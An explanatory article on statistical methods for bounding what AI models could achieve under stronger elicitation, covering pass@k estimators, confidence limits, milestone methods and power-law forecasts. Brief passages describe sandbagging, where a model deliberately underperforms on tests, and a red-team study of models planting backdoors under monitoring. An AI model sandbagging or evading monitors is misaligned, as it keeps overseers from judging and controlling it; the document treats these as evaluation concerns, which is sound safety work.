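# Bounding what an AI model could do with better elicitation: statistical extrapolation from capability tests

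## What an elicitation gap is and what it means to bound one

In AI testing, elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can do, by writing better prompts, attaching tools, training the model further on similar tasks, or letting it try more often or run for longer. A capability test measures performance at one particular level of this effort. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured performance and what the same model would achieve with a specified, stronger effort. Developers, outside evaluators and regulators want to know how large the gap could be before they decide how to release or safeguard a model. They can't try every elicitation method, so they have to infer the answer from smaller tests.

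A mathematics test from the summer of 2026 shows the gap on a single task. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised, and allowed each model 300 dollars and 72 hours per conjecture. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is whether the largest number in a set of n whole numbers must be at least some fixed multiple of 2ⁿ if all the set's subsets have different sums. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found that the answer is no, but the official results count the problem as unsolved because the model spent 405 dollars on it.

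The overspend was accidental. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testing software used an older model's rates, which were about half the real ones, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran on to between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected for this by counting only solutions that had cost $300 or less. The same run therefore counts as a failure at $300 and a success at $405. Even the failure is not conclusive, because the budget tool still showed about $140 remaining when the true $300 had been spent, and a model with the right figure might have paced its work differently. In further attempts with larger budgets and altered set-ups, Astra proved two more conjectures, one for $363 and one for $617, each in one attempt out of three. Its benchmark score is 2 out of 68, from a run that used roughly $20,000 of computing. Over all attempts, which used more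 than $220,000, it resolved 5.

### The parts of a test

The *model* is the trained network, a fixed set of numerical weights that turns text into more text. The *scaffold* is the program around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop to act in. Astra's scaffold included a command line, a text editor, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A *fine-tune* is a version of the model after further training, usually on a narrow kind of task. The Erdős test used none. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with rules for running them, and the *scorer* is whatever determines whether an answer counts. In the Erdős test, the scorer was a program that checks proofs written in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify every step.

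An *attempt* is one independent run of a model on a task (papers also call it a sample, rollout or trajectory). Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *token budget* is the number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt. Providers charge by the token, so a budget can also be set in money. The *sampling budget* is the number of separate attempts per task.

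The two budgets need separate names because outcomes vary from run to run. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports tests on very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same, so it solved eight in all. The second run also used a different scaffold, which may explain part of the difference. The usual measure for repeated tries is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks.

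The literature uses terms more loosely than this. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, treats "evals gap" as a near-synonym of "elicitation gap" and introduces "publication elicitation gap" for the effect of weak elicitation on published research.

### The quantity to be bounded

"What is the best this model could do?" has no answer until someone fixes the terms. Take a model, a set of tasks and a scorer. Let E be a set of permitted set-ups, each of them a combination of scaffold, fine-tune and budget, and let V(e) be the average score the model would get on the tasks under set-up e. The quantity of interest is the best score anywhere in E:

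B(E) = the maximum of V(e) over all e in E

If the tester measured performance under a set-up e₀, the elicitation gap is B(E) − V(e₀). An upper bound on the model's capability is a number U together with grounds for believing B(E) ≤ U. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so "the same model" here means that every set-up starts from the same weights.

The bound is meaningless if any of these parts is missing. Without a limit on budget, for instance, B(E) is trivial, because a program that generated every possible Lean text in order and ran each through the checker would eventually settle every conjecture on the Erdős list that has a proof or a disproof, with no model involved. Without a limit on scaffolds, someone can write a scaffold that contains the answer. Fine-tuning on the solutions has the same effect, and METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, advised against it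 in its elicitation guidelines of March 2024. So E has to exclude set-ups in which people supply the ability and the model merely passes it on, though the difference between a helpful hint and a supplied answer is a matter of degree.

The opposite mistake is to let E shrink, without saying so, to whatever the tester ran. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the standard example. On a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the memory set aside for data. With a scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. A ceiling of 10 percent, though correct for the first scaffold, would have been too low by a factor of seven for the second. *Scaffold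 Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a smaller but still large difference on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 percent under light elicitation and 62.2 percent under heavy elicitation. Both models are now old, and the size of the gap has to be measured separately for each current model.

The tasks and the scorer matter just as much. A model that answers 60 percent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, but real attacks do not come from the set. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, note that changing the prompt, length limit, answer-extraction rule or scorer changes the quantity being measured. The Erdős benchmark gives no credit for a correct argument that the model cannot formalise, so an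 upper bound on the benchmark score does not bound the model's mathematical ability. Formalising can be the larger job. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

The model also has to stay fixed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's running record, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a mass release of proofs by OpenAI. These solutions are relevant to Astra's elicitation gap only if the same pre-release Astra produced them.

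### Why successes and failures count differently

If a model succeeds under some set-up in E, then B(E) is at least as high as the performance there. The 405-dollar disproof establishes that the pre-release Astra can resolve problem 1 with that scaffold at about that cost. One success is enough for this lower bound, but it does not show how often the model would succeed again. Astra resolved problem 1 in two of its four attempts. The success also has to be genuine, which means that the scorer must be right and the answer must not have been in the training data. Epoch AI chose open problems and a formal proof checker for these reasons.

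Failures in the set-ups tested don't put a ceiling on B(E), because B(E) is a maximum over every permitted set-up and may be reached by one that nobody ran. Astra made 172 completed attempts on 56 of the conjectures it never resolved, between two and five on each, and all of them failed. If these had been exact repeats of one set-up, they could have been used to calculate an upper limit on the success rate *for that set-up*, with a stated confidence. But one of Astra's proofs took 41 hours and more than twice the benchmark's budget, and no number of failures at lower budgets could have ruled it out.

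An evaluator can derive an upper bound on B(E) from failures only by assuming something about what was not tried. The assumption might be that performance flattens beyond a certain budget, that a better scaffold adds at most a certain number of points, or that success rates across tasks follow a particular distribution. Some of these assumptions are testable and some have a decent track record, but none follows from the failures alone.

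Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was as good as it could be. That seems right if E is unrestricted, but it is too strong if E is restricted, and their own paper allows for this exception. For misuse by people, evaluators need to consider only what people can elicit, so a team that reliably outdid every relevant attacker at elicitation could bound what those attackers would get. Barnett and Thiergart doubted that any evaluations of 2024 met this condition, but that objection is easier to answer than the claim that no evaluation can establish an upper bound.

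Some evaluators now report their results as lower bounds. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised token budgets to between 10 and 1,000 times the usual defaults, and they still describe the outcome as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit. Where larger budgets brought little gain, they attribute this to their protocol and leave open the possibility that another scaffold would do better. AISI also reports that about 8 percent of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, so a test with a smaller cap would have recorded them as failures.

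*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* observes that METR's "time horizons", which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, are lower bounds in the same sense. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the rest. The resulting lower bounds are not equally tight, so a comparison between two models may partly reflect how much work went into tuning each one's scaffold.

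A test designed to measure average performance may also be poor at finding the maximum. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that large samples are necessary only for measuring the average. A few expensive runs may reveal more about the upper limit if a person steps in to resolve problems unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA or a crashed server.

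### What the bound has to cover

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer's practical definition of a capability evaluation is a test that produces an upper bound on the score particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The Erdős benchmark doesn't meet this definition, and neither do most benchmarks, because nobody vouches for their scores as upper bounds.

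Such an evaluation typically takes four steps, which Clymer illustrates with a study of AI models that write code for a company. First, the evaluator specifies the risk metric, which here is proportional to the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) that a model plants over a deployment. Second, the evaluator chooses a proxy task, here a set of programming problems in which the model tries to plant backdoors while being monitored. The third step is elicitation, in which a red team (people playing the adversary) prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks. Fourth, the evaluator extrapolates from the proxy task to a conservative estimate for the real deployment. Either of the last two steps can create a gap between the test and reality.

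Clymer separates two purposes of elicitation that use much the same techniques. *Human-bounding* elicitation covers what people might do to a model, such as building a scaffold for it or fine-tuning it toward a dangerous task. The red team stands in for those people, and the bound holds if the team at least matches them in labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse a model and are more skilled, but the same isn't true of the whole open-source community. Elicitation methods also improve after a test. A developer that keeps its model secure on its own servers can rerun the test as methods improve and respond to the results, but it loses much of its ability to respond once the weights are public.

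*Generalization-bounding* elicitation covers what the model might do on inputs that nobody tested. Deployment may bring out behaviour that the test did not, even if nobody is trying to elicit it. The extreme case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during a test. The stand-in is then another model that the developer has made to behave as badly as the untrusted model might.

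E contains different things for the two purposes. For the first, it contains whatever a *reference actor* could do, meaning the person or group whose skill, money and access the bound has to cover. An evaluator can at least describe that set and debate what belongs in it. For the second, E must also include the model's conduct in situations that no tester set up, which is much harder to describe. Barnett and Thiergart make nearly the same distinction between misuse by humans and AI systems that act on their own. They consider the second the worse problem, because a misaligned system might use abilities that its evaluators never found.

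### Four kinds of claim

Estimates of what a model could do with better elicitation vary widely in how well they are supported. Singh and Singh distinguish three kinds of statement about repeated attempts: direct estimates, identified sets (intervals, in the cases here) and forecasts that depend on a model of the data. Safety decisions usually need a fourth kind, a judgement that some margin is wide enough. The first three examples below concern Llama-3-70B, an older open model, on 128 competition mathematics problems. Singh and Singh used a public record of 10,000 attempts at each problem. The percentages are average failure rates, so lower means more capable.

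| Kind of claim | What stands behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | A budget that someone actually ran; sampling error only | With 16 attempts per problem, the model fails on 19.3% |
| Identified interval | Every value that fits the data equally well, with no assumed shape for the unobserved part | Judging from 16 attempts per problem, failure at 1,000 attempts lies between 0.003% and 7.6% |
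| Model-based forecast | An assumed curve or distribution, fitted to the data | A fit to 64 attempts per problem predicts 4.3% failure at 1,000 |
| Judgement, as a safety margin | The evaluator's view of how much stronger elicitation could add | The evaluators declare their margin sufficient |

In the full record, the failure rate at 1,000 attempts is about 3 percent, so the forecast was too high by roughly two fifths. The interval in the table is wide because it rests on only 16 attempts per problem. With 64 attempts, the number used for the forecast, it narrows to between 3.08% and 3.19%, much closer to the full record than the forecast was. Singh and Singh computed both intervals as if the tester knew the distribution of success counts exactly, so a real test on 128 problems would leave more uncertainty. The forecast's single figure and its error both came from the assumed distribution.

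The fourth example comes from METR's guidelines. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any *safety margin* they used is sufficient. A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between a measured result and a danger threshold, to allow for the elicitation gap. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and suggested checking the declarations later by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing projected performance with what agents went on to do.

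Large decisions depend on claims of this sort. Barnett and Thiergart found that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contain the idea of a "safety buffer" between the abilities that tests look for and the dangerous ones. They found the same idea implicit in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and in Anthropic's later policy, as these stood in late 2024. Developers use such frameworks to decide whether to keep scaling up a model, how heavily to protect its weights, and whether to deploy it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model's legal classification depends in part on an evaluation of its capabilities. Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They often include an upper bound, usually without a number, in the form of a premise that a model which did not show a capability under test probably cannot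 do harm with it.

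## Upper limits from the attempts actually made

The simplest form of stronger elicitation is to run the same set-up more often. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, an evaluator can use the test results alone to put an upper limit on what more attempts would achieve, without guessing at better scaffolds or fine-tunes. Such limits are weaker than they look, because twenty failures in twenty attempts are still consistent with a model that would very probably succeed at least once in the next twenty.

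### The pass@k formula and its estimator

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is what remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5%, the model has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100.

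For a set of tasks, pass@k is the average of the tasks' individual pass@k values. Putting the average p into the formula instead usually gives a much higher number. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems on which Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average pass@10 for these three problems is 63%. Putting their average success rate of 36% into the formula gives 99%, because this is equivalent to assuming that the hardest problem is as easy as the average one.

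The tester doesn't know p and has only n attempts with c successes. Using c/n in place of p gives estimates of pass@k that are too low on average. For example, in 20 attempts at a task with p = 5%, the chance that the model never succeeds is more than a third, and the estimate of pass@20 is then zero. Averaged over all outcomes, the estimate is 48%, against a true value of 64%. This happens because the pass@k curve flattens as p rises, so a lucky count raises the estimate by less than an unlucky count lowers it.

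Chen and colleagues removed this bias with a different estimator:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, chosen from the n made, that contain no success. If 2 of 20 attempts succeeded, 8,568 of the 15,504 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 44.7%. (Substituting 2/20 for p would have given 41.0%.) The estimator is right on average because each group of k different attempts is a trial that contains no success with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the groups reduces the noise without changing the expected value. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. On their 164 programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

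The method works only when k is no larger than n, because 20 attempts don't contain a group of 21 different ones. No other formula is unbiased for larger k either, because the expected value of anything calculated from n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k. Estimating pass@k for more attempts than the test contained therefore requires extrapolating, with an assumption about how success rates are distributed.

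These upper limits assume that attempts are independent. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) define each attempt as a fresh draw with a fixed probability of success. They point out that this excludes methods in which the model reflects on its earlier answers, repairs code after seeing it fail, or adapts an attack to previous refusals. With those methods, p may rise from one attempt to the next.

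The best settings can also change with the number of attempts. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A higher temperature produces more varied answers, which helps when only one of the hundred has to be right. A limit on p for a set-up chosen to get the best single-attempt score therefore does not apply to someone who chooses their set-up for 100 attempts.

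### When every attempt fails

With no successes, the estimator of Chen and colleagues returns zero for every k up to n. That is an estimate, and a safety decision needs to know how far above zero the truth could be. The standard answer is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, limit. A task with success rate p produces n failures in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

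(1 − p_U)^n = 0.05, so p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 20 attempts fail, the upper limit on the true success rate is 13.9%. At any higher rate, 20 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. If c attempts succeed, the limit is the rate at which c or fewer successes would occur with probability 5%. One success in 20 attempts gives a limit of 21.6%.

For large n the zero-success limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This "rule of three" gives 15% for 20 failures, a little above the exact figure, and 3% for 100 failures (the exact figure is 2.95%). Drug-safety specialists use it to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for that field, traces discussion of the rule in the medical literature to 1975 and warns that a drug may still cause an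 event that was absent from its trial. The numerator is 3 only at 95% confidence. It rises to 3.7 at 97.5% and 4.6 at 99%, which is one reason *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact expression.

To get a limit on what k further attempts would achieve, put p_U into the pass@k formula:

upper limit on pass@k = 1 − 0.05^(k/n)

When k equals n, this limit is always 95%. Twenty failures are compatible with a 95% chance of at least one success in 20 more attempts, and the same is true of a thousand failures and a thousand more attempts. The limit depends only on the ratio of past failures to further attempts, which has to be large for the limit to be of much use.

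| To show that the chance of any success is below | Failures needed per further attempt | Before 20 further attempts | Before 100 further attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 87 | 433 |
| 10% | 28.4 | 569 | 2,844 |
| 1% | 298 | 5,962 | 29,808 |

These figures assume no successes. To show that the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is under 10%, a tester needs about 2,840 straight failures. A test designed to tolerate one success would need about 4,500 attempts.

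The 95% figure is the worst case that the data leave open, so it doesn't mean that the model will probably succeed. A tester who began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely would, after 20 failures, put the chance of a success in the next 20 attempts at 20/41, or 49%. A tester who began by thinking low values of p more likely would get a lower number from the same data. The exact limit doesn't require a starting opinion, but it also doesn't show which values below the limit are likely.

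GPT-6 Astra failed two to five times on each of 56 Erdős conjectures, and so few expensive attempts can exclude little. Even if the attempts are treated as exact repeats, the 95% upper limit on the success rate per attempt is 45% after five failures and 78% after two. The 95% confidence level applies to each conjecture separately, so nearly three of the 56 limits could be wrong on average. A limit on the average success rate over all the tasks requires a different calculation.

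### Sampling until something succeeds

If p is very small, a test with a fixed number of attempts will usually end without a success. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, instead use a method called PassUntil, which keeps sampling until the model has succeeded r times, where r is usually 1 or 2. The estimate of p is r divided by the number of attempts, K. With r = 1, a first success on attempt 40,000 gives an estimate of 1 in 40,000. They cap K at around 100,000 so that sampling doesn't run forever. If a task reaches the cap with no success, the rule of three gives an upper limit on p of 3 in 100,000.

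Hu and colleagues wanted to predict the performance of larger models from smaller ones. Their small models solved some tasks only about once in 100,000 tries, which an ordinary test records as zero. Their PassUntil method detected these rare successes and so showed gradual improvement from one model size to the next. They used the smaller models to predict a 2.4-billion-parameter model's score on the Codex programming problems, and reported a deviation of 0.05%.

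However, a single success gives only a rough estimate of p. If it comes on attempt 40,000, a 90% confidence interval for p runs from about 1 in 780,000 to 1 in 13,000. With r = 1, the estimate is also too high on average, by a factor of about ten for a true rate of 1 in 40,000, because an occasional early success produces a very large value. Waiting for at least two successes and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias, though for an upper bound, overestimating p is less of a problem than underestimating it. PassUntil also needs tasks that a random guess can't solve. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, which hides any small ability the model has.

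The method suits short, cheap tasks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. Making 100,000 attempts at one conjecture would cost 30 million dollars at the Erdős benchmark's limit of 300 dollars an attempt.

### Breaking a hard task into steps

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, tried to estimate the success rates of AI agents on long tasks without having to wait for a full success. One of their techniques, the *milestone method*, divides the task into steps that the agent has to complete in order. The tester starts the agent at the beginning of each step, with all earlier steps already done, and measures how often it completes that step. If p₁ is the success rate on the first step, p₂ the rate on the second given that the first is complete, and so on, then

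P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m

If an agent completes each step of a five-step task in 20 of 100 tries, the estimate for the whole task is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, about 1 in 3,100. A tester who ran the whole task 100 times instead would have only a 3% chance of seeing any success. The 500 short runs take roughly the same computing as 100 full ones, and they give an estimate with a standard error a little under half the estimate itself. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that splitting a task into steps never increases the estimate's variance if the assumptions hold. (The proof drops some small terms from the variance of a product, but the result still holds with them included.) In the five-step example, the variance falls by a factor of about 140.

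The method can produce a very small upper bound from a few failed runs. On a four-step task that Phuong and colleagues called "Implement paper", two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at every step. The published upper bound on the chance of completing the task in one trial was less than 1 in 2,700, at a 97.5% level. Ten failures at the whole task would have given an upper bound of 31% at the same level. The published figure is much smaller because it assumes the agent must pass all four steps, so the modest limits for each step are multiplied together.

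When a model made no progress on even a single step, Phuong and colleagues used *expert best-of-N*. Each time the agent has to act, the tester samples N possible actions and sorts them by the probability the model gives them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. Because the expert supplies some of the ability, the method discounts the result. Choosing the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information from the expert, which is equivalent to multiplying the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

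Suppose a run takes five actions and the expert chooses the first, first, third, second and first proposals. The factors are 1/2, 1/2, 1/12, 1/6 and 1/2, and their product is 1/576, or 0.17%. If the agent had needed no help and the expert had accepted its first proposal every time, the estimate would still be only 1/32, or about 3%.

### How the two methods did in a test

Højmark and colleagues compared both methods with real success rates on ten tasks easy enough to measure directly. The tasks had between two and eight steps and involved a command line, Python programs, and logic or math puzzles. Some came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The agents ran on GPT-4o or, for some of the easier tasks, GPT-3.5. The researchers ran each full task 100 times. For the milestone method, they also ran each step 100 times, each time starting from a randomly chosen successful run of the previous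 step. For expert best-of-N, they did three runs per task, with an expert choosing among 16 proposals at each point.

They graded the full runs in two ways. The strict grading counted a run only if the agent submitted the right answer at every step, in the right order, which guarantees that the milestone assumption holds. The method worked well under this grading, with the real rate falling outside the 97.5% interval on only one task. The other grading, used in the table, counted only the final answer, as anyone trying to get the task done would.

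| Task | Steps | Success rate in full runs | Milestone estimate | Its 97.5% upper end | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 40% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 25% | 17.6% | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 76% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 48% | 31.7% | 39.8% | 1.7% |
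| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 79% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 2 | 95% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 29% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 91% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 0.2% |
| Double then double | 8 | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |

The milestone estimate is below the observed rate on all ten tasks, and on seven of them the observed rate is above the upper end of the interval. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the method systematically underestimates the rate. The results support this, though two of the seven misses are small enough to be noise. On Marathon and Collatz, the observed rate exceeds the upper end by less than two percentage points, which is within the noise of 100 full runs. The other five misses are too large to be noise. On the five-step scavenger hunt, in which the agent follows puzzles from one folder to the next, the agents reached the end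 twice as often as the method predicted.

The milestone method estimates a lower bound on the success rate because it counts only successes that follow the evaluator's listed steps. A run that passes every step in order also produces the right final answer, but an agent can also get there by doing the steps in another order, skipping one, or guessing. Preparing the starting points by hand can push the estimate too high, since a person's clean solution to step one may be easier to build on than anything the agent would have produced. In this test, the starting points came from the agents' own runs.

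Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates had little relation to the real rates, and the highest was 13.8%, on a task that the agents solved 76% of the time. On "Double then double", which the agents completed in 96% of runs, it gave 0.4%, the result of eight halvings. The discount at least halves the estimate at every action, even where almost anything the model proposed would have worked. Højmark and colleagues show that no conversion from bits to probabilities could fix this, because adding enough trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task gives it the same total in bits as a hard one, though the two success rates remain far apart. They also left out failed expert runs. This can only have raised the estimates, but they were still too low on every task.

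An upper bound has to err high, unlike an average score, which can tolerate errors in either direction. Both methods err low. In the five-step task, the estimated success rate was 0.032%. If one attempt in a hundred reaches the goal by an unlisted route, the true rate is about 1%, more than thirty times the estimate. Over 100 attempts, the chance of success is then 65%, not the 3% the estimate implies. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error because it covers only the randomness of the runs. More runs per step would narrow the interval around the same wrong value.

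The models tested are now old and the tasks were few, so the size of the error may not carry over to current agents, though its cause probably does. Højmark and colleagues deliberately picked tasks with a strict sequence, which favours the milestone method, and they expect more complex tasks to have more ways around any fixed list of steps. A more capable agent should also be better at finding these alternatives.

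### Later refinements

Phuong and colleagues' bound applies to one trial of the whole task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of record to bound the chance of success over many attempts, and find that the bound depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. From the "Implement paper" results, with ten failures at each of four steps, they calculate how many attempts at individual steps the agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 attempts (185 with a computer-assisted proof) if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and 10 if the agent keeps each step it has completed.

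To complete a four-step task, an agent that keeps its progress after a failure needs four successes over any number of tries, while one that starts over needs four in a row. In large campaigns, this difference greatly affects how much testing is needed. To show that a million attempts together have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the task, a tester would need about 1,200 failures without a success if progress is always lost, and about 16 million if it is always kept. Agents that save their work to disk are closer to the second case.

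These limits still hold only if every route has been listed, so they do not remove the bias that Højmark and colleagues measured. The agent's chance of success at each step must also never exceed the measured rate for that step, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a simple case to show why an average rate is not enough. Suppose that in one campaign out of ten the agent finds an approach that makes both steps of a two-step task succeed, and in the rest both steps fail. Testing the steps separately would give a 10% success rate for each, and multiplying those rates would give a 1% chance of finishing the task, when the real chance is 10%.

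Other researchers have looked for ways to measure rare successes without fixing the route in advance. Højmark and colleagues suggested weighted ensemble sampling, a technique from molecular simulation, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The procedure runs many samples in parallel, stops at intervals, and shifts effort toward the unfinished texts that the model's internal activity suggests are most likely to end in the rare event. Each sample carries a weight that corrects for the shift. Poor predictions waste computation but, unlike a wrong list of milestones, do not treat any route as impossible. On safety-related tasks, Liu and colleagues report more efficient and reliable estimates than with plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) multiplies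 conditional probabilities, as the milestone method does, but uses a score to set the levels during sampling. It is designed for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

Importance sampling is another option. Expert best-of-N imitates it, but without the right weights. The tester samples from an altered model that produces the event more often, then weights each result by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the main danger. If the altered model seldom takes a route that the original would sometimes take, the weights on that route become huge, and the estimate becomes very noisy or collapses. Route coverage is therefore a problem here too, although the tester can reduce it by choosing a better altered model.

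These newer methods estimate how often a model writes a certain kind of text. To use weighted ensemble sampling on an attempt like Astra's 41-hour proof, a tester would have to save and copy the agent's whole working environment at each stage, including its files and running programs. The tester would also need some signal early in the run that it was likely to produce a proof.

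## Forecasting success at many more attempts

The unbiased estimator of pass@k only works for k up to the number of attempts made. A tester who has made 100 attempts per task and wants to estimate pass@10,000 therefore has to fit a curve or a distribution to the results and extrapolate. The main methods for doing this grew out of experiments from July 2024, in which researchers made enough attempts to measure the whole curve up to 10,000.

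### The curve up to 10,000 attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Its expected value over k attempts is pass@k. Two of Meta's open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four collections: GSM8K and the harder MATH (mathematics word problems), MiniF2F-MATH (theorems to prove in Lean) and CodeContests (competitive programming problems). DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each bug report in a fifth collection, SWE-bench Lite.

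Coverage on SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Very weak models gained even more. Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, rose from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Repetition could also be cheap. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But repetition did not always help. None of the Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

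Brown and colleagues found that one formula described most of their curves reasonably well:

pass@k ≈ exp(−A × k^(−a))

Once pass@k is close to 100%, the average failure rate is close to A × k^(−a), where A and a are positive constants fitted separately for each model and collection. This is a power law, so multiplying the number of attempts by a given factor always reduces the failure rate by the same percentage. With a = 0.37, for example, halving the failure rate takes 6.5 times as many attempts.

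The fit was poor in places, most visibly on MiniF2F-MATH, and Brown and colleagues called their laws less exact than those that relate a model's performance to its training. The formula also approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, whatever its constants are, so it can't describe a set of tasks that includes some the model can never solve.

### Why the average falls so slowly

A power law is surprising here because the failure rate on any single task, (1 − p)^k, shrinks by a constant factor with every attempt. This exponential decline is much faster than a power law.

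Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on 128 MATH problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers had repeatedly tried to get leading models to answer (jailbreaking). The failure rate did fall exponentially on each problem and each request, while the average over all of them fell as a power law. This difference comes from how success rates are spread across tasks. A few tasks have success rates so close to zero that they stay unsolved for thousands of attempts, and at large k they make up nearly all of the remaining failures.

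To derive the power law, let f(p) be the density of success rates, so that f describes how many tasks have a rate near each value of p. The average failure rate after k attempts is

R(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, taken from 0 to 1

For large k, (1 − p)^k is almost exactly e^(−kp), which is negligible unless p is about 1/k or smaller. Only the shape of f near zero therefore matters. Suppose that near zero f(p) is approximately C × p^(a−1), for some positive C and a. Then

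R(k) ≈ C ∫ p^(a−1) e^(−kp) dp

Substituting u = kp turns p^(a−1) dp into k^(−a) u^(a−1) du, and the power of k comes out of the integral:

R(k) ≈ C × k^(−a) × ∫ u^(a−1) e^(−u) du = C × Γ(a) × k^(−a)

The last integral is the gamma function Γ(a), which doesn't depend on k. The shape of the task density near zero therefore determines the exponent of the power law. If a is 1, the density is flat near zero and failure falls as 1/k. If a is below 1, the density rises steeply toward zero and failure falls more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions an average that falls as k^(−a) must come from a density of this shape.

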